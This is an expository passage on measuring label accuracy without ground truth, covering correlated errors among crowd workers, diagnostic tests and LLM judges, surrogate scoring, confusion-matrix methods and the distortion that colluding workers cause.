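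### Shared errors among people and medical tests

Joglekar and colleagues found correlated errors, which they blamed on hard items, in all three of their datasets. In one, 19 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether 48 pairs of sports photographs showed the same athlete. In another, 402 workers answered 60 questions about images, and in the third, students on an online course graded assignments that staff had also graded. In each dataset, all the workers gave the same answer on some items, but only 52% did on others.

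Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate several diagnostic tests without knowing who is ill. They usually use a latent class model, which treats the disease as a hidden category and, in its basic form, assumes that the tests err independently. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, this assumption may fail because tests measure the same biomarker or because all of them work less well on patients with a milder form of the disease. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that a wrong assumption about dependence can bias estimates of both the tests' accuracy and the share of people who are ill.

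The bias can be very large. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) discusses data on 666 hearing examinations in which researchers compared three tests with a reliable reference test. The data come from Pepe and Janes, whose paper *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) concludes that the three-test formulas have no basis when independence fails.

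| | False alarms, by reference test | False alarms, by model | Missed cases, by reference test | Missed cases, by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 40% | 13% | 34% | 16% |
| Test 2 | 36% | 13% | 38% | 24% |
| Test 3 | 54% | 31% | 25% | 10% |

With both kinds of error counted, the tests were right about 63%, 63% and 58% of the time, but the model's estimates were 85%, 81% and 80%.

Spencer also covers a study of 954 University of Maryland graduates. Researchers used three differently worded questions to ask whether they had ever received a bad grade, then checked the registrar's records. Two of the questions missed about a quarter of the people with a D or an F. The model's estimates for those two questions were only 2% and 1%, presumably because someone who hides or forgets a bad grade does so each time.

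Spencer explains the pattern by building on a 1988 result by Uebersax. A latent class model finds the hidden category that best accounts for the agreement, and this category may not be the disease. Suppose that once we know whether someone is in the hidden category, knowing their true disease status doesn't help predict their test results. A healthy person's chance of a false alarm is then a weighted average of the chance of a positive result for people outside the category and the chance for people inside it. The model reports only the first figure, which is lower if the test is any good. The same argument applies to missed cases, so the model understates both kinds of error. In the trick-item example, the hidden category is the species the bird looks like, and workers recognise that species 90% of the time.

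Assuming that errors are independent when they aren't may still be better than treating one imperfect source as the truth. In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, the wrong assumption of independence biased the estimates, but treating one imperfect test as the truth was much worse.

### Language models as labellers

Companies now use language models to label data, often asking several models to judge the same item. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of more than 350 models. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. On a second set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate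 models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

That measure shows whether models choose the same wrong answer. Two wrong yes/no labels always match, so for those labels the relevant measure is whether models get the same items wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for models that judged which of two responses was better. They used response pairs from RewardBench and from PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety. The last column of the table shows the accuracy that the matching equation would give if the judges were equally good and had the accuracy and error correlation that the study found.

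| Judges | Dataset | Accuracy | Error correlation | Accuracy implied by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | RewardBench | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Three Gemini models | RewardBench | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | RewardBench | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
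| Three Gemini models | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.91 |

Shared mistakes make the three strongest judges on RewardBench appear to have an error rate of about 3% instead of 8%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, judges who are right 71% of the time would appear to be right 91% of the time.

These figures depend on the reference answers being correct. If a reference answer is wrong, every judge that gets the item right will seem to have made the same mistake. If 5% of RewardBench's reference answers were wrong, the three strongest judges could have produced their figures while erring independently and being right 97% of the time. The same explanation for PKU-SafeRLHF would require about a quarter of the reference answers to be wrong. When Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of the reference answers, the error correlation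 among the ten open judges rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But those judges made many mistakes of their own, so the test is less informative about the strongest models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. By a standard formula, n votes with an average error correlation of ρ are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, which gives 2.2 for the nine models. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent models would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

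### Workers who answer with chatbots

Human workers can also share a language model's mistakes by pasting in its answers. Suppose worker 1 does the job properly and is right 90% of the time, while workers 2 and 3 use the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time and always gives them both the same answer. Then C₂₃ is 1, and workers 2 and 3 each have a correlation of 0.48 with worker 1. The three-worker formula gives accuracy estimates of 100% for workers 2 and 3 and 74% for worker 1.

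How often workers appear to use AI depends on the platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for signs of it, such as pasted text, in a survey about drones they ran in July and August 2025. Of about 50 participants on each platform, they flagged fewer than 10% on Prolific, which is a platform for research studies, and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for software that completes a whole survey by itself. Their tests flagged 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person.

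Both studies used surveys, so the rates for labelling jobs may differ. A yes/no label also gives the buyer no writing to examine. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, therefore look for agreement that chatbot use can't explain. The buyer asks a language model to label the items and groups them by its answers. Within each group, a worker gains a point for matching a peer on the same item and loses one for matching the peer's answer to a different item. If both workers copy the buyer's model, they match equally often on same and different items and score zero. Workers who notice something the model missed will match more often on the same item.

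The method works fully only if the buyer's model accounts for everything the workers' chatbots have in common. In tests with five models and two sets of subjective questions, the chatbots' answers remained somewhat correlated after accounting for the buyer's model. When the buyer and the workers used the same model, people's answers were still more strongly correlated than the chatbots' answers, so the scores could expose workers who copied or guessed on some items. Catching workers who combine their own judgement with the chatbot's in more elaborate ways may require many gold labels. The score also measures only whether a worker adds information, not how often they are right.

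### Sorting items by difficulty

If hard items cause the correlation, the buyer can estimate accuracy separately for easy and hard items. In the example with clear and blurred photographs, this gives 100% for the clear half and 50% for the blurred half, which average to the correct 75%. Joglekar and colleagues tried this on the student grades, calling an item easy if more than 90% of the graders agreed. Some of their confidence intervals for the graders' error rates had been too narrow. After the split, the intervals covered the true rates at least as often as they should.

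Sorting items by agreement uses the same labels twice, first to judge difficulty and then to estimate accuracy. Suppose three workers are each right 80% of the time on every item, so no item is harder than another. They will still be unanimous on 52% of items by chance. If the buyer treats those items as easy and estimates accuracy separately for each group, the estimate is 100% for the easy items and 50% for the rest, or 76% overall. That is four points too low, whereas the estimate would have been correct without sorting. A larger crowd makes the sorting more reliable, but trick items, on which workers make the same mistake, will still end up among the easy ones.

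Difficulty may also explain only a small part of the correlation. Kohli sorted items by how much the 100 people disagreed about them. If the models had shared only this difficulty, their error correlation would have been about 0.06 instead of 0.39. Language models evidently also fail together on items that people don't find hard.

### Modelling the dependence

Another approach is to estimate the covariances as part of the model. But n workers have n(n − 1)/2 agreement rates and the same number of covariances, so the agreement rates cannot also determine the n accuracies. Using the full pattern of answers still gives too few equations. Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020), in *Algebraic Ground Truth Inference*, count 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 unknowns for n yes/no classifiers when any dependence between them is possible. For three classifiers that is 15 unknowns, while the frequencies of the eight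 possible answer patterns give only seven independent equations.

The analyst therefore has to assume that most of the covariances are zero or follow a simple pattern. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, adopted a step-by-step procedure because they found that the extra terms left no unique solution. Knowledge of how the workers operate can help, since a buyer may know, for example, that two models share training data. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with two similar models and one different one, in which a method that assumes independence picks the wrong label even though it is given each model's accuracy.

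The data may not be enough to tell which assumption about shared mistakes is right. Albert and Dodd found that with few diagnostic tests, models that assume different patterns of dependence between errors can fit about equally well yet imply different accuracies. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the estimated accuracies are correct.

### Checks that need a fourth worker

Three workers have three pair correlations and three unknown reliabilities, so the formula can usually fit the correlations exactly. The false accuracies of 0.83, 0.87 and 0.74 reproduce the agreement rates perfectly. Sometimes the formula returns an impossible value, so the buyer can tell that something is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues, for example, got an accuracy of 1.001 for one of three programs that classified mushrooms. But on another dataset they estimated that three programs were 60% to 67% accurate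 on the more common label, when the programs were right about 70% of the time, and they count this as a success.

With a fourth worker, the buyer can check whether errors are independent. If they are, the three products C₁₂C₃₄, C₁₃C₂₄ and C₁₄C₂₃ must be equal, as two of them had to be in the ring of four. If worker 4, with an accuracy of 0.6, joins the trio in which workers 2 and 3 share mistakes, the first two products are 0.0384 but the third is 0.0576. The buyer can then tell that the model is wrong, but not which pair shares mistakes, workers 2 and 3 or workers 1 and 4.

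Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues make a similar check by estimating accuracies from each of the four possible trios and comparing the results. For four systems that identify internet users for advertisers, the estimates for each system differed by less than half a percentage point. They conjecture that only independent errors can produce such consistency. This can't be true in general, because if four equally good workers find the same photographs hard, every trio will also give identical estimates, all of them too high.

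Shared mistakes can sometimes be detected from how often all four workers agree. In the example with clear and blurred photographs, four workers are unanimous on 56.3% of items, whereas independent workers with the estimated accuracy of 85% would be unanimous on 53.1%. This gap is small, so detecting it takes many items, and with trick items there is no gap.

### Going back to gold labels

Gold labels reveal trick items as well as hard ones. In the trick-item example, the accuracy estimated from agreement is 90%, but accuracy on gold questions averages 82%. For one worker, this gap reaches two standard errors after about 90 gold questions. If a large crowd answers the same questions, about 36 are enough, because the average of many workers varies less. The gold questions must be a random sample of the job. If the buyer uses only clear photographs, the gold score will be too high, like the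 estimate from agreement.

Gold labels can also make the other methods safer. NIH, the US government's medical research agency, describes a follow-up in which Albert and Dodd added the true disease status of some patients. Doing this for even a small percentage of patients made the accuracy estimates insensitive to the assumed pattern of dependence.

Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure both the judges' accuracy and the mistakes they share. Shared mistakes are harder to measure, particularly among good judges. A judge who is right 92% of the time makes only about eight mistakes in 100 trusted examples, which is too few to estimate precisely how often two judges are both wrong on the same example.

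## What if errors are lopsided, or there are more than two possible answers?

Under the one-coin model, a worker is equally accurate whether the true answer is "yes" or "no", but many real workers are not. For example, someone who answers "yes" only when certain will miss many buntings but seldom report one that isn't there. We need two error rates to describe this worker. The miss rate, e₁, is the probability of answering "no" when the truth is "yes", and the false-alarm rate, e₀, is the probability of answering "yes" when the truth is "no". Overall accuracy then also depends on the prevalence, π, the share of items whose true answer is "yes".

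### Why a crowd that misses most buntings looks excellent

Suppose 10% of the photographs show a bunting. Each worker catches 20% of the buntings and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other photographs. Their accuracy is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.99, or 91.1%. Two workers agree on 68% of the buntings, mostly because both miss them, and on 98% of the rest. Overall they agree on 95.0% of the photographs, which gives an estimated accuracy of 97.4% under the matching equation. The buyer would put the error rate below 3% when it is almost 9%, and could not tell from the agreement rate that each worker misses four out of five buntings.

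The equation rates workers who answer "no" to everything even higher, as perfect, because they always agree. Their true accuracy is 90%, nearly as high as that of the workers who try, although their labels carry no information. When one answer is rare, accuracy is a poor measure of a worker's usefulness, even if the buyer measures it correctly. With two error rates, a spammer is anyone who says "yes" equally often whatever the truth, so their miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to one.

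The overestimate arises in the same way as with trick items. The workers' reliability is −0.6 on buntings and 0.98 on the other photographs, and the pair correlation averages the squares of these numbers, which removes the minus sign. The estimate is never too low if all workers have the same two error rates, but it can be if they lean in opposite directions. For example, if half of the photographs show buntings, and one worker recognises 95% of buntings and 75% of grosbeaks while another does the reverse, both are right 85% of the time. They would agree on 72.5% of the photographs, and the buyer would estimate their accuracy at 83.5%.

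### Pairs of workers leave the prevalence open

The agreement rate lumps together two kinds of match, "yes" with "yes" and "no" with "no". A buyer who counts them separately learns more. Let d be a worker's catch rate minus their false-alarm rate. It is zero for a spammer, and under the one-coin model it equals the reliability θ. For workers 1 and 2, take the share of items that both call "yes" and subtract the product of their individual "yes" shares. If errors are independent given the truth, the result is

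X₁₂ = π(1 − π)d₁d₂

This has the same form as the pair correlation, so the three-worker formula still works, with one extra factor:

d₁² = X₁₂X₁₃/(X₂₃π(1 − π))

Worker 1's "yes" share then gives the two rates separately. But using the formula requires knowing the prevalence, which we can't get from the pair counts. In the table, both explanations fit three workers' "yes" shares and the number of matches between each pair of them.

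| | Share of "yes" answers | Catch rate and false-alarm rate if prevalence is 10% | Catch rate and false-alarm rate if prevalence is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 18% | 90%, 10% | 66%, 6% |
| Worker 2 | 16% | 70%, 10% | 52%, 7% |
| Worker 3 | 14% | 50%, 10% | 38%, 8% |

*Universalizing Weak Supervision* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2021) solves equations of this kind for trios of independent label sources, assuming that the prevalence is known. Its error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of items, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many items. Estimates can converge this slowly because the formula takes a square root. If a worker's d is close to zero, an error of 0.0001 in d² can become an error of 0.01 in d.

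A buyer who doesn't know the prevalence needs more information, which can come from a third report on each item, a second batch of items or a few very good workers.

### Counting how often three reports are all "yes"

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, use the third report. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, set out the same solution in a compact form. The buyer draws three workers at random for each item and records three frequencies. M₁ is the chance that one report is "yes", M₂ the chance that two are both "yes", and M₃ the chance that all three are. Write a for the crowd's average catch rate, 1 − e₁, and b for its average false-alarm rate, e₀. In a large crowd with independent errors,

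M₁ = πa + (1 − π)b
M₂ = πa² + (1 − π)b²
M₃ = πa³ + (1 − π)b³

These are three equations in three unknowns, and they reduce to a quadratic. Let A = a + b and B = ab, so that a and b are the two roots of

z² − Az + B = 0

Since a² = Aa − B and b² = Ab − B, weighting the two by π and 1 − π and adding them gives M₂ = AM₁ − B. Multiplying each by its own root before adding gives M₃ = AM₂ − BM₁. Solving this pair of equations for A and B gives

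A = (M₃ − M₁M₂)/(M₂ − M₁²)
B = (M₁M₃ − M₂²)/(M₂ − M₁²)

In the example, the workers say "yes" to 2.9% of the photographs, two workers both say "yes" to 0.409%, and three all say "yes" to 0.08009%. These frequencies give A = 0.21 and B = 0.002. The roots are 0.20 and 0.01, which are the true catch rate and false-alarm rate. The prevalence is (M₁ − b)/(a − b) = 0.019/0.19 = 10%. If the workers always say "no", M₂ − M₁² is zero and the formulas have no answer, so the buyer learns that the labels are uninformative and does not rate the workers as perfect.

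The quadratic's two roots are the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, but it doesn't show which is which. All three frequencies would be the same if the catch rate were 1%, the false-alarm rate 20% and the prevalence 90%. Wang and colleagues choose the order in which the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to less than one. The total is 0.80 + 0.01 = 0.81 with the original rates and 0.99 + 0.20 = 1.19 with the rates swapped. Their choice assumes only that workers say "yes" more often when it is true than when it is false, so it allows a crowd that misses most of the buntings. Liu and Chen prove that knowing whether "yes" is the true answer to more or less than half of the items would also settle the order.

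Asking a fourth worker adds nothing to the solution. The same step as before gives M₄ = AM₃ − BM₂, so the first three frequencies determine the fourth. Liu and Chen prove that they also determine all higher frequencies. A buyer could still check the model by comparing the predicted M₄ with the observed one, but this would take many photographs, because in this example four workers would all say "yes" to fewer than two in 10,000.

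The third frequency is also hard to estimate when events are rare. Among 10,000 photographs, the buyer should see about eight where all three reports are "yes", but chance will produce 11 or more nearly one time in five, and five or fewer about as often. If the other two frequencies were exactly right, 11 such photographs would raise the estimated catch rate from 20% to 29% and lower the estimated prevalence from 10% to under 5%. Five would make the estimated false-alarm rate negative. As with pairs, drawing different people for each item adds an error in a small crowd. Liu and Chen show that this error is at most 3/(N − 3) for M₃ when N − 1 peers are available.

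### Surrogate scores

The equations give the crowd's average error rates. To measure one worker, Liu and Chen use the other workers to estimate these rates, then compare the worker's answer on each item with that of a random peer. A surrogate scoring rule corrects the comparison for the peer's errors. It was designed for payments, but it also works as an estimator of accuracy. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the rule assigns these scores:

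| | Peer says "yes" | Peer says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Worker says "yes" | (1 − e₀)/(1 − e₀ − e₁) | −e₀/(1 − e₀ − e₁) |
| Worker says "no" | −e₁/(1 − e₀ − e₁) | (1 − e₁)/(1 − e₀ − e₁) |

With peers like those in the example, agreeing on "yes" scores 5.21 and agreeing on "no" scores 1.05. Answering "no" when the peer says "yes" scores −4.21, while answering "yes" when the peer says "no" scores only −0.05. The second penalty is small because a peer who misses 80% of buntings gives little reason to doubt a "yes". If the photograph does show a bunting, a worker who says "yes" scores 5.21 with probability 0.2 and −0.05 with probability 0.8, an average of 1. A worker who says "no" averages 0. If there is no bunting, "no" averages 1 and "yes" averages 0. The average score over many items is therefore the worker's true accuracy, which is 90% for someone who always says "no".

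The scores are noisy because the rule divides by 1 − e₀ − e₁, which is 0.19 here. Liu and Chen show that the variance rises with the inverse square of this number. Even if the buyer knew the peers' error rates exactly, measuring one of the example's workers against a single peer per item would take nine or ten times as many items as using gold labels.

Liu and Chen tested the error-rate estimates on seven sets of 50 to 90 yes/no questions with known answers. Between 20 and 51 people answered each set.

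| Questions | True miss rate | Estimated miss rate | True false-alarm rate | Estimated false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals, first study | 53% | 51% | 23% | 19% |
| State capitals, second study | 45% | 45% | 22% | 22% |
| State capitals, third study | 49% | 47% | 15% | 11% |
| General knowledge | 49% | 35% | 45% | 31% |
| Skin lesions | 29% | 13% | 43% | 29% |
| Art prices, first study | 26% | 23% | 67% | 59% |
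| Art prices, second study | 13% | 13% | 61% | 57% |

The method did well on state capitals, and on art prices it detected that people were wrong about most items of one kind. But none of the 14 estimates is too high, and those for general knowledge and skin lesions are 14 to 16 points too low. Shared mistakes would produce this pattern. Such mistakes are likely here because, according to Wang and colleagues, the researchers who collected the data wanted questions that the majority would probably get wrong.

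Wang and colleagues used surrogate scores to identify good forecasters before anyone knew the outcomes. On each question, they averaged the forecasts of the top-scoring tenth of the crowd, or of the top ten people if that was more. Over 14 datasets, the average Brier score (a measure of squared error) was 0.225, compared with 0.290 for averaging everybody. Four other ways of scoring people against their peers did about as well, so the gain doesn't depend on using surrogate scores. Wang and colleagues warn against relying on such scores when forecasters have talked to each other or are programs trained on similar data.

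### Two batches with different prevalence

Medical and veterinary researchers often have only two tests for a disease and no reliable way to tell who has it. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough to estimate the error rates if researchers apply both to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. The six unknowns are two error rates for each test and one prevalence for each population. Each population gives three independent frequencies, because the four possible pairs of results must add up to 100%, so there are six equations. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains that three tests in a single population are also enough, since there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies.

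A buyer with only two workers could use this design. Suppose workers 1 and 2 from the earlier table, with catch rates of 90% and 70% and false-alarm rates of 10%, also label a batch in which 30% of the photographs show buntings. Worker 1's share of "yes" answers rises from 18% to 34%, and worker 2's from 16% to 28%. The extra buntings cause both increases, so the ratio of 16 points to 12 is the ratio of d₁ to d₂, which the buyer would otherwise need a third worker to find. Together, the shares of "yes" answers and the values of X₁₂ in the two batches determine both prevalences and all four error rates, apart from the mirror image in which "yes" and "no" are swapped.

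The design depends on three assumptions, which *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists: prevalence differs between the populations, each test has the same error rates in every population, and the tests err independently given the animal's true state. The second may be hard to satisfy with human workers. A worker who has seen hardly any buntings may become less ready to report one, and the batch with fewer buntings may contain more lookalikes.

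Researchers still use the method. *Large-scale evaluation of bacteriological-based method and qPCR performance for Brucellosis diagnosis* applies it to two tests for a livestock infection, one that grows the bacteria and one that detects their DNA. The researchers divided slaughtered cattle and buffaloes into four populations, by species and blood test result, because they expected the infection to be more common in some than in others.

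### More than two options

Suppose now that each question has k possible answers, and that workers are equally accurate on all of them and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Lehner's equation then gives the agreement rate:

q = p² + (1 − p)²/(k − 1)

Multiplying by k − 1 and collecting terms gives kp² − 2p + 1 − (k − 1)q = 0, and the quadratic formula gives

p = [1 ± √((k − 1)(kq − 1))]/k

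If workers agree on 52% of four-option questions, the square root is √(3 × 1.08) = 1.8. The two solutions for p are 0.7 and −0.2. A probability can't be negative, so the accuracy must be 70%, and the buyer doesn't need to assume that the crowd is mostly right.

The lower root is negative, and so can be ruled out, whenever the square root is greater than 1. This happens when q exceeds 1/(k − 1), which requires workers to be right more than 2/k of the time, or 50% for four options and 20% for ten. The ambiguity never goes away with two options, because q would have to exceed 1. With more options, it remains only below the threshold. For example, an agreement rate of 28% on four-option questions fits an accuracy of either 40% or 10%.

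The methods for individual workers also work with more than two answers. Reliability becomes (kp − 1)/(k − 1), which is still 1 for a perfect worker and 0 for a guesser, and the pair correlation becomes (kq − 1)/(k − 1). The correlation of two workers is still the product of their reliabilities, so the three-worker formula needs no other change. The lowest possible reliability, that of an always-wrong worker, is −1/(k − 1) instead of −1. If even one worker is right more than 2/k of the time, the mirror image is ruled out for the whole crew, because reversing that worker's reliability would put it below this minimum.

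All of this assumes that mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong answers, and the estimate can be wrong if one of those answers is popular. Suppose everyone who gets a four-option question wrong picks the same wrong option. Two workers who are each right 40% of the time will both be right on 16% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 36%. They agree on 52%, from which the formula would again return 70%. Workers who are right 60% of the time would also agree on 52%, so the agreement rate is ambiguous again, and the buyer can't tell from it that anything is wrong.

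Milder concentration distorts the accuracy estimates less, especially for good workers. If two wrong workers chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as the language models that Kim and colleagues tested did, but their errors were otherwise independent, workers with a true accuracy of 70% would appear to be 72% accurate, and those with a true accuracy of 50% would appear to be 59% accurate.

### Recovering every kind of mistake

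Some popular wrong answers are predictable from the true label. If people often mistake wolves for huskies but seldom for poodles, a confusion matrix can describe each worker's mistakes. This is a table that gives the probability of each answer for each true label. Dawid and Skene used this model. With five labels, each worker's matrix contains 20 independent numbers. The model doesn't cover a wrong option that is tempting only on one particular question, because workers then share a mistake that the true label doesn't explain.

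*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* recovers these matrices from tables that count how often two workers give each possible pair of answers. In the bunting example, suppose another worker never raises a false alarm. All the photographs that partner calls buntings are buntings, so worker 1 will say "yes" to 90% of them, which is worker 1's catch rate. If another partner never misses a bunting, the photographs that partner rejects contain none, and worker 1 will say "yes" to 10% of them, which is worker 1's false-alarm rate. Less accurate partners pick out mixed groups, and worker 1's share of "yes" answers for those groups falls between 10% and 90%. The buyer can therefore use the highest and lowest shares as worker 1's two rates without knowing which partners are good. This also determines the prevalence, because a catch rate of 66% could not produce a group with 90% "yes" answers.

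With more than two labels, an algorithm called MultiSPA records worker 1's mix of answers for each answer that each partner gives. Each mix is a weighted average of worker 1's mixes for the true labels, which are the columns of worker 1's confusion matrix. With three labels, all the recorded mixes therefore lie inside a triangle whose corners are those columns. To find the corners, MultiSPA picks the mix that is longest as a vector, removes that direction from all the others, and repeats until it has one corner per label. It then does the same for the other workers.

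The result is exact if, for each label, some partner always recognises it and never gives it to anything else. If the partners only come close to this, the result is approximate. For example, if 5% of the photographs that the best partner calls buntings are something else, worker 1's catch rate is estimated at 86% instead of 90%. One very good worker can be the partner for every label, but only for people who share items with them, so the paper suggests assigning items so that every pair of workers has some in common. A second algorithm, MultiSPA-KL, starts from these estimates and adjusts all the matrices together to fit the tables. With three or more labels, it can succeed even when no worker is close to perfect on any of them, provided the workers' strengths vary enough. With only two labels, its condition is as strict as the ideal one for MultiSPA, so a pairwise method still needs excellent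 partners for yes/no questions.

The program can't determine which true label each corner represents. It may recover the different mixes of answers that worker 1 gives for different true labels, but not which mix belongs to which label. With two labels there are two possible assignments, the familiar mirror images, and with five there are 120. The usual remedy is to assume that workers give the correct label more often than any particular wrong one.

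Methods that use triples of workers need weaker assumptions about how good the best workers are, but they need more data. In one of the paper's experiments, ten programs sorted 3,575 nursery-school applications into four categories. Each program labelled a random 20% of them, so any two programs had about 143 applications in common and any three had about 29. MultiSPA-KL mislabelled 13% of the applications, compared with 20% and 44% for two methods based on triples and 20% for a majority vote.

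On a five-option Mechanical Turk job in which 177 workers rated web search results, MultiSPA-KL had an error rate of 14.6%, compared with 26.9% for the majority vote and 16.0% for Dawid and Skene's method started from the majority vote. On a four-option job about dog breeds, the figures were 15.5%, 17.9% and 15.9%, in the same order. These tests measure the final labels, which can be good even when the estimated matrices of individual workers' mistakes are rough. The paper checks the matrices only in simulations, where the true ones are known. With 25 workers who each labelled about a fifth of 10,000 items, MultiSPA-KL recovered the matrices about as precisely as the better of the two triple-based methods.

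## What can dishonest or colluding workers do to the estimate?

So far we have assumed that workers make only honest mistakes. But some workers want the fee without doing the work, and others may want a particular answer to win. They can answer at random, deliberately give the wrong answer, or collude with other workers by agreeing on what to answer. Random answers do little harm to the estimate, and deliberately wrong ones can be useful, but a minority of colluders can appear more accurate than the honest majority.

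### Random and reversed answers

Spammers who guess independently fit the one-coin model, with a reliability of 0. If 30% of a large crowd guesses and the rest are right 80% of the time, the average accuracy is 71%. Pairs of workers match on 58.8% of items, and the matching equation correctly gives 71% from that rate.

Spammers who always answer "yes" do more damage. They match one another on every item, so they have the same effect as colluders even if they have never been in contact. The buyer can't just expel everyone who only answers "yes", because a good worker who happens to get only photographs of buntings will do the same. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) proves that filtering workers this way can misclassify almost all of them.

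An inverter works out the answer and then gives the opposite one. If honest workers are right 80% of the time, an equally skilled inverter is right 20% of the time and matches an honest worker on only 32% of items. Their pair correlation is negative, as it was for the worker who mixed up the two bird species. If inverters are few, the buyer can reverse their labels. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) reports that identifying malicious workers and exploiting their answers can make the crowd more accurate than it would be without malice.

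The same paper describes craftier adversaries who give wrong answers only on difficult items. Suppose honest workers are right on 95% of the easy half of the items and 65% of the hard half. An equally skilled worker who reverses only the hard answers is right on 65% of all items. In a large honest crowd, the shortcut formula would estimate this worker's accuracy at 77%. Reversing all of the worker's labels would make them less accurate, because the easy ones are nearly all correct.

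If most of the crowd inverts its labels, the buyer picks the wrong one of the matching equation's two mirror-image solutions. With 70% inverters and 30% honest workers, the average accuracy is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38%, but the equation returns 62%. This is unlikely on a paid job because an inverter has to work as hard as an honest worker for no more pay, and if it does happen, a misunderstood instruction is a more likely cause than malice.

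### How a minority of colluders can outrank honest workers

Workers can save effort by colluding. Song, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, list three forms of collusion: workers do a task together and submit the same answer, some workers copy from others, or one person registers several accounts and submits the same answer from each.

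Suppose a share f of a large crowd gives one common answer to each item, chosen without looking at it, while the honest workers err independently and have reliability θ. Two colluders always match, so their pair correlation is 1. Two honest workers have a correlation of θ². A colluder and an honest worker match half the time, which is a correlation of 0. With a randomly chosen partner, the average correlations are therefore

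colluder: f
honest worker: (1 − f)θ²

A colluder has a higher agreement rate than an honest worker whenever the colluding share of the crowd, f, is greater than θ²/(1 + θ²). This threshold is about 4% if honest workers are right 60% of the time, 14% if they are right 70% of the time, 26% at 80%, 39% at 90%, and exactly 50% if they are always right.

The table shows the estimates from the matching equation and the large-crowd shortcut when honest workers have an accuracy of 0.80. The colluders' true accuracy is 0.50 throughout.

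| Share of colluders | True average accuracy | Estimated average | Estimate for honest workers | Estimate for colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | – |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The estimated average accuracy hardly changes, so the buyer can't detect the collusion from it. It is lowest at the threshold, and each additional colluder beyond that raises it.

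Weighting votes by these estimates can be worse than ignoring them. Suppose each item gets ten labels, four of them from colluders. With the log-odds weights for the 40% row, the colluders have a combined weight of 7.7 and the six honest workers 5.1. The colluders outvote the honest workers even when all six disagree with them, so only half of the final labels are correct. A simple majority vote, with ties settled by a coin flip, would get 73% right, and the honest workers on their own would get 94%.

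Methods that rely on strong correlations are even easier to manipulate. In Triangular Estimation, Bonald and Combes evaluate each worker using the two others whose correlation is furthest from zero. If two workers collude on every item, they are that pair for every honest worker. An honest worker's correlation with each of them is 0, so the formula returns a reliability of 0. With three colluders, each is evaluated using the other two and receives a reliability of 1. Three accounts could therefore appear perfect and make everyone else appear to be guessing, however large the crowd. The algorithm fails here because collusion violates its assumption that workers are independent.

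### Are such attacks rare?

Few people may be willing to go to this trouble for a few cents a label. There is good evidence that some workers are careless or lazy. Jagabathula and colleagues cite studies of workers who give every item the more common label, or who answer the first few items carefully and the rest at random. Song and colleagues cite two studies from 2016 which found that a large proportion of workers on platforms such as Mechanical Turk communicate and collaborate through online forums. But workers who discuss which jobs pay well do not necessarily share answers.

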